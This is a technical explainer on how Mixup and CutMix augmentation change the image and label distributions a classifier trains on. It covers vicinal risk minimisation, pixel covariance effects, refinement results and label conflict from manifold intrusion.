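# How Mixup and CutMix Change the Data Distribution a Classifier Learns

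## Mixup, CutMix and standard training

Mixup and CutMix train an image classifier on mixtures of pairs of images. Mixup takes a weighted average of two images pixel by pixel, like a double exposure, and averages their labels with the same weights. CutMix replaces a rectangle in one image with the same region of another and divides the label between the two by area. Both are forms of data augmentation, which alters training images to get more variety from a fixed collection. Unlike most augmentations, such as flipping or cropping, they can produce images that would never have been in the original collection, such as a cat overlaid on a dog. This raises the question of what a classifier learns from such images.

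### What standard training minimises

An image classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters. An image goes in as an array of pixel values, and one probability per class comes out. With the classes cat, dog and horse, the output for some photograph might be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the photograph shows a cat, its training label is (1, 0, 0). This is a one-hot label: all the probability sits on one class. A loss function then turns the mismatch between output $p$ and label $y$ into a single number. The usual choice is cross-entropy,

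$$\ell(p, y) = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k .$$

With a one-hot label, only one term of the cross-entropy sum is nonzero, so the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.36 when it is 0.7, and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

What one would like to minimise is the expected loss over $P$, the true distribution of images and labels that the classifier will meet. Nobody has access to $P$. What people have is $n$ training examples, so they minimise the average loss over those:

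$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Standard training minimises the average loss over the $n$ training examples, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation (ERM). This amounts to replacing the true data distribution $P$ with one that puts weight $1/n$ on each training example. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) points out that, with cross-entropy, the average loss is zero exactly when the classifier outputs the one-hot label for every training image. A large network can approach zero loss by memorising the images, and the average loss does not constrain its outputs between them.

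In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) argued against standard training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM). ERM is classically guaranteed to converge as long as the size of the model does not grow with the amount of training data, but neural networks do grow with it. One of their examples is a network with a million parameters for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes.

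### Training on a neighbourhood

An older proposal fills in some of the empty space. In 2000, Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, replaced each isolated training point with a small cloud of probability around it. Vicinal risk minimisation (VRM) is the practice of minimising the average loss over those clouds:

$$\frac{L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_n}{n}, \qquad L_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)\sim V_i}\,\ell(f(x), y),$$

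where $V_i$ is the cloud around example $i$, its neighbourhood or vicinity, and $L_i$ is the expected loss on an image and label drawn from that cloud. If $V_i$ is a bell curve around $x_i$ with the label held fixed, VRM means adding random noise to the training images. If $V_i$ covers small shifts and rotations, it means ordinary augmentation. Shrinking the neighbourhood to a point brings back standard training.

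*FMix* (Harris, Marcu and colleagues, 2020) describes the classical theory as resting on the strong assumption that the vicinal distribution precisely matches the true one. If so, the theory cannot justify any augmentation that produces impossible images. In the original VRM paper, Chapelle and colleagues are less strict. They say that whether VRM generalises depends on how close the estimated distribution is to $P$ and how large a class of functions the training can choose from. A poor estimate can still work if the class is small enough, and even ERM, which uses a very naive estimate, can give good results. An exact match is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and the unrealistic look of Mixup and CutMix images does not settle whether training on them is a mistake. It does make the training harder to justify, particularly since neural networks are not a small class of functions.

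Mixup also broadens the idea of a neighbourhood. In the original scheme, a neighbour of a cat picture is a slightly altered cat picture and keeps the label "cat". In Zhang and colleagues' version, an image's neighbourhood runs along straight lines to every other training image, whatever its class, and the label changes along the way. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) places standard training, VRM and Mixup in one framework, where all three minimise a plain average loss and differ only in the distribution over which they take it.

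### One formula for both methods

Take two training examples $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ and a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Mixup and CutMix are both cases of a formula that Park, Yun and Chun (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, use to study them together:

$$\tilde x = M \odot x_1 + (1 - M) \odot x_2, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda) y_2 .$$

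Here $M$ is an array the size of the image, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The label $\tilde y$ is a soft label, which spreads probability over more than one class. The two methods share the label formula and differ only in $M$.

Mixup interpolates between two images by setting every entry of $M$ to $\lambda$, so each pixel is a weighted average of the two originals. CutMix pastes part of the second image onto the first by setting $M$ to 0 inside a randomly placed box and 1 outside it. FMix, by Harris and colleagues, also pastes, but uses irregular shapes instead of a box. The sides of the CutMix box are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times the width and height of the image, so the box covers a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the area and the first image keeps the share $\lambda$. Park and colleagues instead give the box a fraction $\lambda$ of the area. The two conventions produce the same mixtures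 when $\lambda$ has a symmetric distribution and the pairs are randomly ordered.

Two images of four by four pixels, with 1 for white and 0 for black, illustrate the difference. Image A is white on the left half and black on the right, and its class is "vertical". Image B is white on the top half and black on the bottom, and its class is "horizontal". With $\lambda = 0.75$, each side of the CutMix box is $\sqrt{1-\lambda} = 0.5$ of the image's side, or two pixels. In this example, the box is in the centre.

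```
A          B          Mixup                  CutMix
1 1 0 0    1 1 1 1    1    1    0.25 0.25    1 1 0 0
1 1 0 0    1 1 1 1    1    1    0.25 0.25    1 1 1 0
1 1 0 0    0 0 0 0    0.75 0.75 0    0       1 0 0 0
1 1 0 0    0 0 0 0    0.75 0.75 0    0       1 1 0 0
```

Both mixed images have the label 0.75 vertical, 0.25 horizontal. In the Mixup image, both edges still run all the way across, but there are two greys that appear in neither original. The CutMix image contains only black and white, but the boundary between them has a shape that appears in neither original.

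Training on the soft label works as before. The loss is $-0.75\log p_{\text{vertical}} - 0.25\log p_{\text{horizontal}}$, which is the average of the losses for the two original labels, weighted by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Its minimum is 0.56, at the output (0.75, 0.25). If the network gives "vertical" a probability of 0.99, the loss is 1.16. A confident correct prediction drives the loss towards zero with one-hot labels, but with soft labels the loss stays above zero and rises when the network is overconfident.

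### Choosing the mixing weight

Mixup and CutMix draw $\lambda$ for each mixture or each batch of images, usually from the Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution. Its density is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$, which is symmetric around one half, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the images mix. When $\alpha = 1$, all values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. When $\alpha$ is below 1, $\lambda$ tends to be close to 0 or 1, so many mixtures consist almost entirely of one image. At $\alpha = 0.2$, for example, about two in three mixtures take more than 90% of their content from a single image, compared with one in five at $\alpha = 1$. When $\alpha$ is above 1, $\lambda$ tends to be close to one half.

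*Mixup Regularization* (El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) shows that as $\alpha$ goes to 0, $\lambda$ is always 0 or 1 and Mixup becomes standard training. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, $\lambda$ is always one half and the network trains only on even blends. Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, they preferred values between 0.1 and 0.4 because large values led to underfitting. *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) uses $\alpha = 1$ in all its experiments.

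In CutMix, the final $\lambda$ often differs from the value drawn. Yun and colleagues' algorithm places the centre of the box uniformly over the image, cuts off any part that extends past the edge, and resets $\lambda$ to the exact share of pixels kept from the first image. With $\lambda = 0.75$, the whole box fits only if its centre lies in the middle half of the image in both directions, which happens one time in four. A box centred on a corner covers only a sixteenth of the image, which raises $\lambda$ to 0.94. Averaged over all positions, a draw of 0.75 becomes about 0.81. For such a draw, CutMix therefore keeps more of the dominant image than Mixup does, so comparisons that match the two methods on $\alpha$ do not quite match them on mixing strength.

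Both implementations pick each image's partner by shuffling the current batch and mixing it with the original batch. The two images can belong to the same class. With ten equally common classes, this happens about one time in ten, and the label then stays one-hot although the image is still a mixture. The mixed distribution covers all pairs of training images with all values of $\lambda$ and, in CutMix, all box positions. For CIFAR-10, there are 2.5 billion ordered pairs, not counting different values of $\lambda$.

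### Where the methods came from

Interpolating training examples is older than deep learning on images. In *SMOTE*, Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) devised a method of the same name for data where one class is rare. It creates extra examples of that class on the line segments between near neighbours. Each new point lies a random fraction of the way from one example to the other, as the review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes. Both examples belong to the same class, so their labels don't need to be mixed.

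Several lines of work began mixing examples across classes at nearly the same time. Between-Class learning began with sounds, where a mixture of two recordings is still a sound. Tokozume, Ushiku and Harada (2017) extended it to images in *Between-class Learning for Image Classification*. They conceded that a blend of two photographs makes no visual sense to a person, but argued that this does not matter because convolutional networks (the dominant image classifiers of the time) treat pixel values partly as waveforms. Their method draws the mixing ratio from a uniform distribution and mixes only images from different classes. They presented preliminary results in July 2017, and Mixup followed in October. Mixup draws the ratio from a Beta distribution and can mix any two examples, including two from the same class.

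Inoue (2018), in *Data Augmentation by Pairing Samples for Images Classification*, used an even simpler method, averaging two images equally and keeping only the first one's label. This works even though the label ignores one of the images and the network cannot tell which. Over many draws, the same blend of a cat and a dog is labelled "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, so the output that minimises the average loss is 50% each. A soft label gives the network that average directly. When Inoue used both labels on CIFAR-10, the results barely changed.

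CutMix builds on Cutout as well as Mixup. Cutout, from *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017), blanks out a contiguous patch of each training image so that the network cannot rely on one distinctive part of an object. Yun and colleagues objected that the blank patch wastes pixels, and filled it with part of another image. They also objected to Mixup, whose images they called locally ambiguous and unnatural. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 70 methods, most of them derived from either Mixup's blending of the whole image or CutMix's local replacement.

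### Terms for judging a classifier

The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the most probable class given each image, which gives it the lowest possible error on the true distribution. If 70% of the images that look exactly like a certain blurry photograph show cats and 30% show dogs, it predicts "cat" and its error rate on those images is $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$.

Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. If a classifier makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence and 72 are correct, it is overconfident by $0.80 - 0.72 = 0.08$. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions with similar confidence and averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If 60 predictions have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and another 40 have confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.65, the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$. Because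 the gaps are absolute, the ECE alone does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence and takes little computation. It divides the network's raw scores by a single number $T$, fitted on held-out data, before they are converted to probabilities. Scores of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.88$. With $T = 2$ they become 1 and 0, and the probability falls to $e/(e+1) = 0.73$. A $T$ below 1 raises confidence instead. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

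### A different distribution

Both methods plainly change the distribution on which the network trains. Whether this changes what the network learns is less obvious, and in one simple case it does not. Hanselle and colleagues work out Mixup for a linear model with an intercept and a squared-error loss. Because the model is linear, its error on a mixture is the same mixture of its errors on the two originals. The Mixup loss then comes to

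$$(1-2c)\,(\text{mean squared error}) + 2c\,(\text{mean error})^2,$$

where $c$ is the average of $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, or 1/6 when $\alpha = 1$. The ordinary least-squares fit already has a mean error of zero, so it minimises both terms at once. Training on the mixtures gives exactly the same model as training on the originals.

The result fails under small changes to the setup. Hanselle and colleagues give one dataset where switching to cross-entropy changes the solution, and another where adding a squared input term does. Image classifiers differ from the simple case in both respects. The mixed distribution may affect the features they extract, the boundaries they draw between classes, their confidence, or some combination of these. This leaves open in what sense either method teaches the network a different distribution.

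## What blending and pasting do to the distribution of images

Labels aside, a mixing method distorts the image distribution if its mixed images follow a different distribution from real ones. Mixup and CutMix both do this. Most of the difference shows up in the range of values each pixel takes and in the covariance of each pair of pixels, which measures how strongly the two tend to be bright or dark together.

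The calculation assumes that the two images are independent draws from the same distribution and that the mask does not depend on either image. Mixup and CutMix come very close to meeting these assumptions because they pair images at random. Park and colleagues note that some other methods choose the mask based on the images' content, and that the results do not apply to those methods.

### Blending lowers contrast

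Let $\mu_j$ be the mean value of pixel $j$ and $C_{jk}$ the covariance of pixels $j$ and $k$ in real images. In a Mixup image, pixel $j$ deviates from its mean by

$$\lambda(x_{1j}-\mu_j) + (1-\lambda)(x_{2j}-\mu_j).$$

The covariance is the average product of this expression and the same expression for pixel $k$. The products that pair a pixel of one image with a pixel of the other average to zero, because the images are independent. The remaining two give $\lambda^2 C_{jk}$ and $(1-\lambda)^2 C_{jk}$. Averaging over the mixing weight leaves

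$$\operatorname{Cov}(\tilde x_j, \tilde x_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\right] C_{jk}.$$

Setting $j = k$ gives the variance, which shrinks by the same factor. When $\lambda$ follows a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution, the factor is $(\alpha+1)/(2\alpha+1)$. This is 2/3 at $\alpha = 1$, where $\lambda$ is uniform, and 0.86 at $\alpha = 0.2$. The standard deviation of each pixel, a rough measure of contrast, falls by 18% at $\alpha = 1$ and 7% at $\alpha = 0.2$.

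Blending leaves the average image unchanged. It shrinks every variance and covariance by the same factor, so the correlation between any two pixels also stays the same. The loss of contrast is easy to correct, since dividing deviations from the mean by $\sqrt{\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2}$ would restore the variances. Harris and colleagues point out that Tokozume and colleagues used a normalised mixture in their method for images.

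Rescaling cannot restore the original distribution, though. Suppose a pixel is black (0) in half of all images and white (1) in the other half. In a Mixup image with $\alpha = 1$, both source pixels are black a quarter of the time and both are white a quarter of the time. In the remaining half, the mixed pixel takes a grey value between 0 and 1. Its variance falls from 1/4 to 1/6, as the formula predicts. Rescaling can reverse that drop, but it cannot remove the grey values, which the pixel never had in the original images, or separate the two superimposed images.

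### Pasting breaks long-range relations

In a CutMix image, pixel $j$ is copied unchanged from the same position in one of the two source images. Both sources have the same distribution at that position, so the distribution of pixel $j$, taken alone, does not change. A pixel that is black in half the original images and white in the rest keeps those proportions after CutMix.

Pairs of pixels do change. If pixels $j$ and $k$ come from the same image, their covariance is $C_{jk}$, as in a real image. If they come from different images, they are independent and their covariance is zero. Overall,

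$$\operatorname{Cov}(\tilde x_j, \tilde x_k) = \Pr(M_j = M_k)\, C_{jk}.$$

The probability depends on where the two pixels lie, as shown below for CutMix with $\alpha = 1$ and a box centred uniformly at random.

| Pair of pixels | Covariance factor, Mixup | Covariance factor, CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| A pixel with itself (variance) | 0.67 | 1 |
| Neighbours at the centre of a 32 × 32 image | 0.67 | 0.96 |
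| Middle row, a quarter of the width apart | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Middle row, half the width apart | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Opposite ends of the middle row | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Opposite corners | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Along the middle row, CutMix preserves the covariance between two pixels better than Mixup when they are up to about three tenths of the image's width apart, and worse when they are farther apart. The pixels' position in the image also matters. Opposite corners usually both come from the first image, because the box seldom reaches either.

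The benefit at short range depends on the mask being in one piece. Suppose a method chose the source of every pixel separately, taking the first image with probability $\lambda$. This would still be pasting, and each pixel would keep its own distribution, but two neighbours would come from the same image with probability $\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2$, the same factor as in Mixup. For a similar reason, Harris and colleagues require their masks to have "local consistency", meaning that nearby pixels should mostly share a source. A setting in their method, FMix, controls how ragged the masks are, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell when the masks were too ragged.

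### Small neighbourhoods in a convolutional network

A convolutional network first applies small filters, often three by three pixels, at every position of the image. Later layers combine the results, so their units respond to larger areas. Whether a mixed image gives a unit unusual input therefore depends partly on the size of the area that unit responds to.

When CutMix pastes a 16 × 16 box into the centre of a 32 × 32 image, only 14% of the 900 possible 3 × 3 windows cross the edge of the box. The rest contain an untouched piece of a real image. After two layers of 3 × 3 filters, the window is 5 × 5 and 33% of windows cross the edge. After four layers, it is 9 × 9 and 89% do. In a Mixup image, every window of every size contains a blend of both source images.

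The filters are linear, so the first layer's response to a Mixup image is a weighted average of its responses to the two originals, with the same loss of contrast. At each position, its response to a CutMix image exactly matches its response to one original or the other, except in a narrow strip along the edge of the box. There the image breaks sharply along a perfectly straight line and neither side continues into the other, which rarely happens in real photographs. Harris and colleagues also see the square edges as a remaining distortion, and give this as one reason for FMix's irregular shapes.

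They also say that CutMix enlarges the training data "without distorting the data distribution". The covariances support this for single pixels and small windows, but not for whole images. An illustration by Yun and colleagues is consistent with the claim at the smaller scale. Using a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained without either method, they mapped which parts of a mixed image counted towards each of two dog breeds. In the CutMix image, the maps located each dog in its own region. In the Mixup image, Yun and colleagues describe the network as confused about which cues to use. The illustration used a single pair of dogs, so it is only suggestive.

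### Three hard cases

The local account predicts that pasting will cause problems when a class depends on the overall layout. For example, a dataset might contain images whose left and right halves are each plain black or plain white, labelled "same" or "different" according to whether the halves match. Neither half alone reveals the class. Pasting the right half of an all-white image onto an all-black one gives an ordinary "different" image, although both originals were "same". Blending the two gives a uniform grey image, which never occurs in the original data, but its halves still match, as the class "same" requires.

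Few real tasks have classes defined only by layout. Bengali handwriting has some of this structure, since each written unit, or grapheme, combines a root with optional marks for vowels and consonants. Harris and colleagues trained networks to recognise all three components, and the networks got the whole grapheme right 87.6% of the time with standard training, 89.2% with Mixup, 91.1% with CutMix and 91.9% with FMix. One plausible reason is that the components are themselves fairly local shapes. Pasting therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy on structured images, but this experiment did not test a class that exists only in the layout.

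CutMix suits texture images better than Mixup does, because any reasonably large patch of gravel or woven cloth identifies the material. A CutMix image of two textures therefore shows two materials side by side. Mixup can create a third texture, as when horizontal stripes blended with vertical stripes make a plaid, which might be a class of its own.

Small objects cause a different problem, because CutMix can cover them completely. Suppose that a bird occupies the central quarter of the image's width and height. With CutMix at $\alpha = 1$, the pasted box misses the bird in 23% of mixtures, covers part of it in 54% and covers all of it in 23%. In the last case, only background remains from the bird picture, and if the partner image also has a small object in the centre, the box contains that whole object. Mixup only makes the bird fainter, although at a small mixing weight the bird may be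 too faint to recognise.

### Affinity and diversity

Covariances treat all pixels alike, whether or not they matter for the classes. Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation*, proposed two measures that use a classifier instead. The first is affinity. They train a network on clean images, meaning images without the augmentation under study, and then compare its accuracy on augmented and clean validation images:

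$$\text{affinity} = \frac{\text{accuracy on augmented images}}{\text{accuracy on clean images}}.$$

If a network scores 90% on clean images and 72% on augmented ones, the augmentation has an affinity of 0.8. A value of 1 means that the augmentation doesn't change the network's accuracy. In a toy problem with two bell-shaped classes, affinity falls only when the data shift relative to the decision boundary. A standard statistical distance between the distributions rises for any shift, including irrelevant ones.

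Their second measure, diversity, is the final training loss with the augmentation divided by the final training loss without it. The idea is that more varied data are harder to fit. Affinity instead uses a network trained on clean images and describes how unfamiliar the augmented images are to it.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10, with ten training runs each, and 225 on ImageNet, with one run each. An augmentation with low affinity could still improve accuracy. Rotating half the images by 45 degrees, for example, had an affinity below 0.83 but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than two points. In 99.1% of pairs of augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet, the one with the better test accuracy also had higher affinity, higher diversity, or both.

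These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. If accuracy, affinity and diversity were all unrelated, about 75% of pairs would still pass. If higher affinity always came with lower diversity, every pair would pass, whatever the accuracies. *DivAug* (2021) found that higher affinity does tend to come with lower diversity. The more informative finding is that augmentations with higher affinity did consistently better at a fixed diversity, and higher diversity generally helped at a fixed affinity.

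The study provides little evidence about Mixup and CutMix. It plots Mixup on CIFAR-10, where Mixup had higher affinity than two popular automated policies, AutoAugment and RandAugment, but it gives no values for Mixup and does not test CutMix. Its definitions of affinity and diversity also fit mixed images poorly. Affinity assumes that an augmented image keeps its label, so measuring it with soft labels requires choosing which answer counts as correct. Soft labels also raise the measured diversity without making the images more varied, because even a perfect network has a positive loss on them, which averages 0.5 for two different classes when $\lambda$ is uniform.

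*EntProp* (2024), which presents a training method built around images that give uncertain predictions, compares Mixup and CutMix indirectly. It argues that Mixup raises uncertainty more than CutMix because Mixup changes the entire image. A small network trained with the method on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset reached 79.4% accuracy with Mixup and 81.4% with CutMix. Under adversarial attack, where images are slightly altered to cause errors, Mixup did better, with 55.2% accuracy to CutMix's 50.8%. These results fit the explanation but could have other causes.

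### The gap in training loss

He, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Data Augmentation Revisited*, measured the gap by comparing a single network's loss on augmented training images with its loss on clean ones. They argue that test performance depends only on the clean loss and the amount of data. Their bound on the test error treats augmented images as if they were additional independent examples and assumes that a term for the gap is small, so it works better as motivation than as a guarantee.

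On CIFAR-100, a network trained with Mixup had a loss of 1.356 on mixed images and 0.098 on clean ones. The figures were 0.785 and 0.014 with CutMix, and 0.003 and 0.001 with standard training. Mixup's clean loss corresponds to a typical probability of 91% for the correct class, compared with 99% for CutMix. He et al. concluded that Mixup creates the largest gap of the methods they tried.

The comparison is uneven because CutMix was applied with a probability of 50%, so the network also trained on many clean images. If 0.785 is the average loss over clean and CutMix images, the loss on the CutMix images alone is about 1.5, which is higher than Mixup's. Soft labels account for around 0.5 of the loss on mixed images for both methods. The figures show that both methods leave a gap, but not that Mixup images are harder to fit than CutMix images.

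To explain why training on such different images helps, He et al. divide a network's features into major ones, which carry a lot of information about the class, and minor ones, which carry little. When an augmentation makes a feature vary strongly, putting weight on that feature raises the average loss, so training pushes the weight towards zero. An augmentation therefore helps if it mainly disturbs the minor features. In digit recognition, for instance, inverting the colours is harmless, but mirroring the digits is not. The derivation assumes that the label stays fixed, whereas Mixup and CutMix change it, so the derivation explains them only loosely. It also fits poorly with later evidence in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (2024) that CutMix helps networks learn rare features.

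### Finishing on clean images

If mixing suppresses minor features that are still of some use, a final period of training on clean images might recover them. He and colleagues call this refinement. They trained most of their CIFAR networks for 400 epochs, or passes through the data, with mixing, and then for 50 epochs without it, keeping only ordinary crops and flips. The accuracies on CIFAR-100, in per cent, were:

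| Network | Standard | Mixup | Mixup, refined | CutMix | CutMix, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 75.79 | 78.95 | 80.85 | 79.75 | 80.46 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 81.15 | 82.11 | 84.25 | 82.75 | 83.40 |
| Shake-Shake | 82.87 | 84.22 | 85.19 | 84.51 | 84.64 |

CutMix led on all three networks before refinement, and Mixup led on all three afterwards. On the smallest network, refinement also cut the clean training loss from 0.098 to 0.002 for Mixup and from 0.014 to 0.001 for CutMix. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where refinement raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained using Mixup with $\alpha = 0.5$ from 77.26% to 77.65%.

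Results on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, are evidence against the idea that CutMix gains less simply because its networks had already trained on clean images. When He and colleagues applied CutMix to every batch, refinement added 0.6 points, compared with 1.0 when they applied it half the time. Mixup with $\alpha = 0.5$ gained 1.7 points, although CutMix on every batch was still more accurate after refinement, at 65.9% to 65.1%. Mixup does seem to leave more for clean training to repair, but the gain does not simply rise with the amount of mixing.

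Part of the gain may come from more varied data rather than from closing a gap. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues mirrored every CIFAR-10 image throughout training and reached 89% accuracy. Switching the mirroring off partway raised this to 92%. The unmirrored images were new to the network, so the switch also made its training data more varied. A network trained only on mixtures might benefit from its first clean images in the same way. They also found that the best time to switch was not always near the end of training.

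Object detection gives a clearer sign that mixing can suppress useful information. A detector has to find where objects are, which a classifier can largely ignore. He et al. used their ImageNet networks as the starting point for detectors on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with marked objects. Detection scores, out of 100, were 72.0 with standard training, 67.4 with Mixup and 73.3 with Mixup plus refinement. They did not test CutMix, but Yun et al. had done so with a different detector and no refinement, scoring 75.6 with standard training, 73.9 with Mixup and 76.7 with CutMix. One would expect this pattern if superimposing two scenes blurs information about location and pasting keeps it.

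## The labels that mixing implies and when they are wrong

Mixup and CutMix compute the label of a mixed image from λ, regardless of what the image shows. The label can conflict with the training data if the mixture lands very near a training image with a different label. It can also be wrong if the mixture looks like a real image of a class that the label omits or gives too little weight. An error of this second kind may not conflict with any training image, so a network can fit it without difficulty.

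### The mixed-data optimum

The mixed-data optimum is the classifier that minimises the expected loss on the mixed distribution. Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*, derived its form for Mixup. Take a point $x$ in the space of images and a ball of radius ε around it, and suppose that the classifier must give the same output $p$ everywhere in the ball. Let $w_k$ be the total weight of class $k$ in the labels of the mixtures that land there, counting each mixture by how often it occurs. The ball then contributes a cross-entropy loss of

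$$-\sum_k w_k \log p_k .$$

Since the probabilities must sum to one, the minimum is at

$$p_k = \frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The best prediction at a point is therefore the average label of all the mixtures that land in a small ball around it, and this average approaches the exact optimum as the ball shrinks to nothing. This averaging doesn't depend on how the images were mixed, so the same result holds for CutMix.

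Mixup fixes the ideal output along every line segment between two training images, whereas standard training fixes it only at the images themselves. The resulting ideal function can jump suddenly. Chidambaram and colleagues give an example with four points arranged in a cross, where the top and bottom points belong to one class and the left and right points to another. Except at the centre, the ideal output assigns 100% probability to the first class along the vertical segment and to the second class along the horizontal segment. At the centre, it assigns 50% to each. Neural networks are usually continuous functions, so they can only approximate these jumps.

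### Three points on a line

The same paper has a simpler example in which the approximation goes wrong. The training set consists of the numbers 0, 1 and 2, with classes A, B and A. Mixup chooses among nine ordered pairs with equal probability, and some of the mixtures land near point 1:

| Pairs | Share of draws | Lands near 1 when | Label there |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/9 | always | B |
| (0, 2) and (2, 0) | 2/9 | λ is close to one half | A |
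| Point 1 with 0 or 2, either order | 4/9 | nearly all the weight is on point 1 | mostly B |
| (0, 0) and (2, 2) | 2/9 | never | none |

As α grows, λ concentrates around one half. Mixtures of 0 and 2 then almost always land near point 1, and mixtures of point 1 with a neighbour almost never do. As a result, the share of all mixtures that land near point 1 tends to 2/9 with label A and 1/9 with label B. The average label at point 1 therefore tends to 2/3 for A, which is the wrong class.

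Chidambaram and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden units on these three points. At point 1, the network gave A a probability of 0.156 at α = 1, 0.603 at α = 32 and 0.650 at α = 128, so it classified the point correctly at α = 1 and wrongly at the two larger values. With a ball of radius 0.12, chosen to match the 0.156, the averaging formula gives similar probabilities of 0.57 at α = 32 and 0.65 at α = 128.

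The failure depends on the network's output not changing sharply enough near point 1. If the ball shrinks to nothing while α stays fixed, mixtures of 0 and 2 rarely land inside it, but the pair (1, 1) always does. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the exact optimum classifies every training point correctly on any finite dataset, at any α. A network whose output spiked at point 1 and fell back immediately on both sides would make no mistake, but ordinary training doesn't produce such a function here.

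An α of 32 is far above the values people use, but the problem also appears at α = 1 if the line has more points. With ten points in alternating classes, each point pairs with itself in only one draw in a hundred, and many more pairs straddle it. Mixup training failed to fit these ten points. Standard training did not fit them completely either, so part of the difficulty may come from the small network.

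The formula also gives the optimal prediction between training points. In the three-point example with α = 1, mixtures of 0 and 1 that land at 0.5 are labelled half A and half B, while mixtures of 0 and 2 that land there are labelled pure A. The optimal prediction at 0.5 is 67% A, because 0 and 2 are twice as far apart as 0 and 1, so their mixtures spread over twice the distance and land near 0.5 half as often. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (Baena, Drumetz and Gripon, 2022) states a one-dimensional version of the optimum that counts every pair equally, which incorrectly gives 75% A.

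### Do real images contradict each other?

The three-point failure needs a training point that lies between two others, at least one of them from a different class. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the problem disappears without such points. Suppose that no training point $x$ of one class can be written as

$$x = \lambda u + (1-\lambda) v, \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

where $u$ is any training point and $v$ is a training point of another class. The mixed-data optimum then gives the correct class a probability of 1 at every training point and is continuous there.

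With thousands of pixel values per image, three images are very unlikely to lie exactly on a line, but they might come close enough to confuse a network. Chidambaram and colleagues tested this with an extreme setting, α = 1024, at which about 95% of mixing weights fall between 0.478 and 0.522. They trained a ResNet-18 for 50 epochs on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On all three datasets, its accuracy on the original training images was within one percentage point of standard training.

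It is surprising that the network recovers the right classes so quickly, since it trained almost entirely on even blends. In each epoch, only about one image in the whole dataset is paired with itself. The blends do contain the necessary information. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that six or more points drawn at random from a continuous distribution can be worked out from the midpoints of all their pairs. This does not explain why a network trained by gradient descent recovers the right classes so quickly.

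They also measured how close the mixtures came to training images of a class other than the two mixed. The smallest Euclidean distances were 11.4 on MNIST, 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100. A deep network's output can change steeply over short distances, so these gaps are large enough for it to fit the mixture and the training image separately. The search covered one epoch of mixtures from a fifth of each dataset, so a full search might find closer pairs. Still, the fit to the original images is good evidence that Mixup rarely creates labels that conflict with those of the original images in these datasets.

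### Mixtures that look like another class

A classifier can fit the training images and still learn wrong labels for other images. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, pointed out that a mixture can resemble a real image of another class. In their example from MNIST, an even blend of a "1" and a "5" looks like an "8", but Mixup labels it half "1" and half "5". They called this manifold intrusion, where the manifold is the set of all valid images. It is a form of label conflict, which occurs when a mixed image's label disagrees with what the image shows.

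Guo and colleagues assume that every valid image has exactly one correct label. If a blend of two classes is a valid image, its correct label puts all the probability on one class, but Mixup splits the probability between two. They concluded that intrusion causes underfitting, because no classifier can then fit both the real images and the mixtures.

The argument proves that intrusion is harmful when it happens, but not that it happens often. As evidence that it does, Guo and colleagues reported that Mixup with its default α raised the error rate on four of eight datasets. Two of these were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a fifth of the training images, where the error rose from 7.68% to 7.88% and from 28.47% to 29.39%. On the full versions, it fell from 5.53% to 4.24% and from 25.6% to 21.14%. Intrusion is a poor explanation for this difference, because two randomly chosen images are just as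 likely to blend into a third class whether the dataset is large or small.

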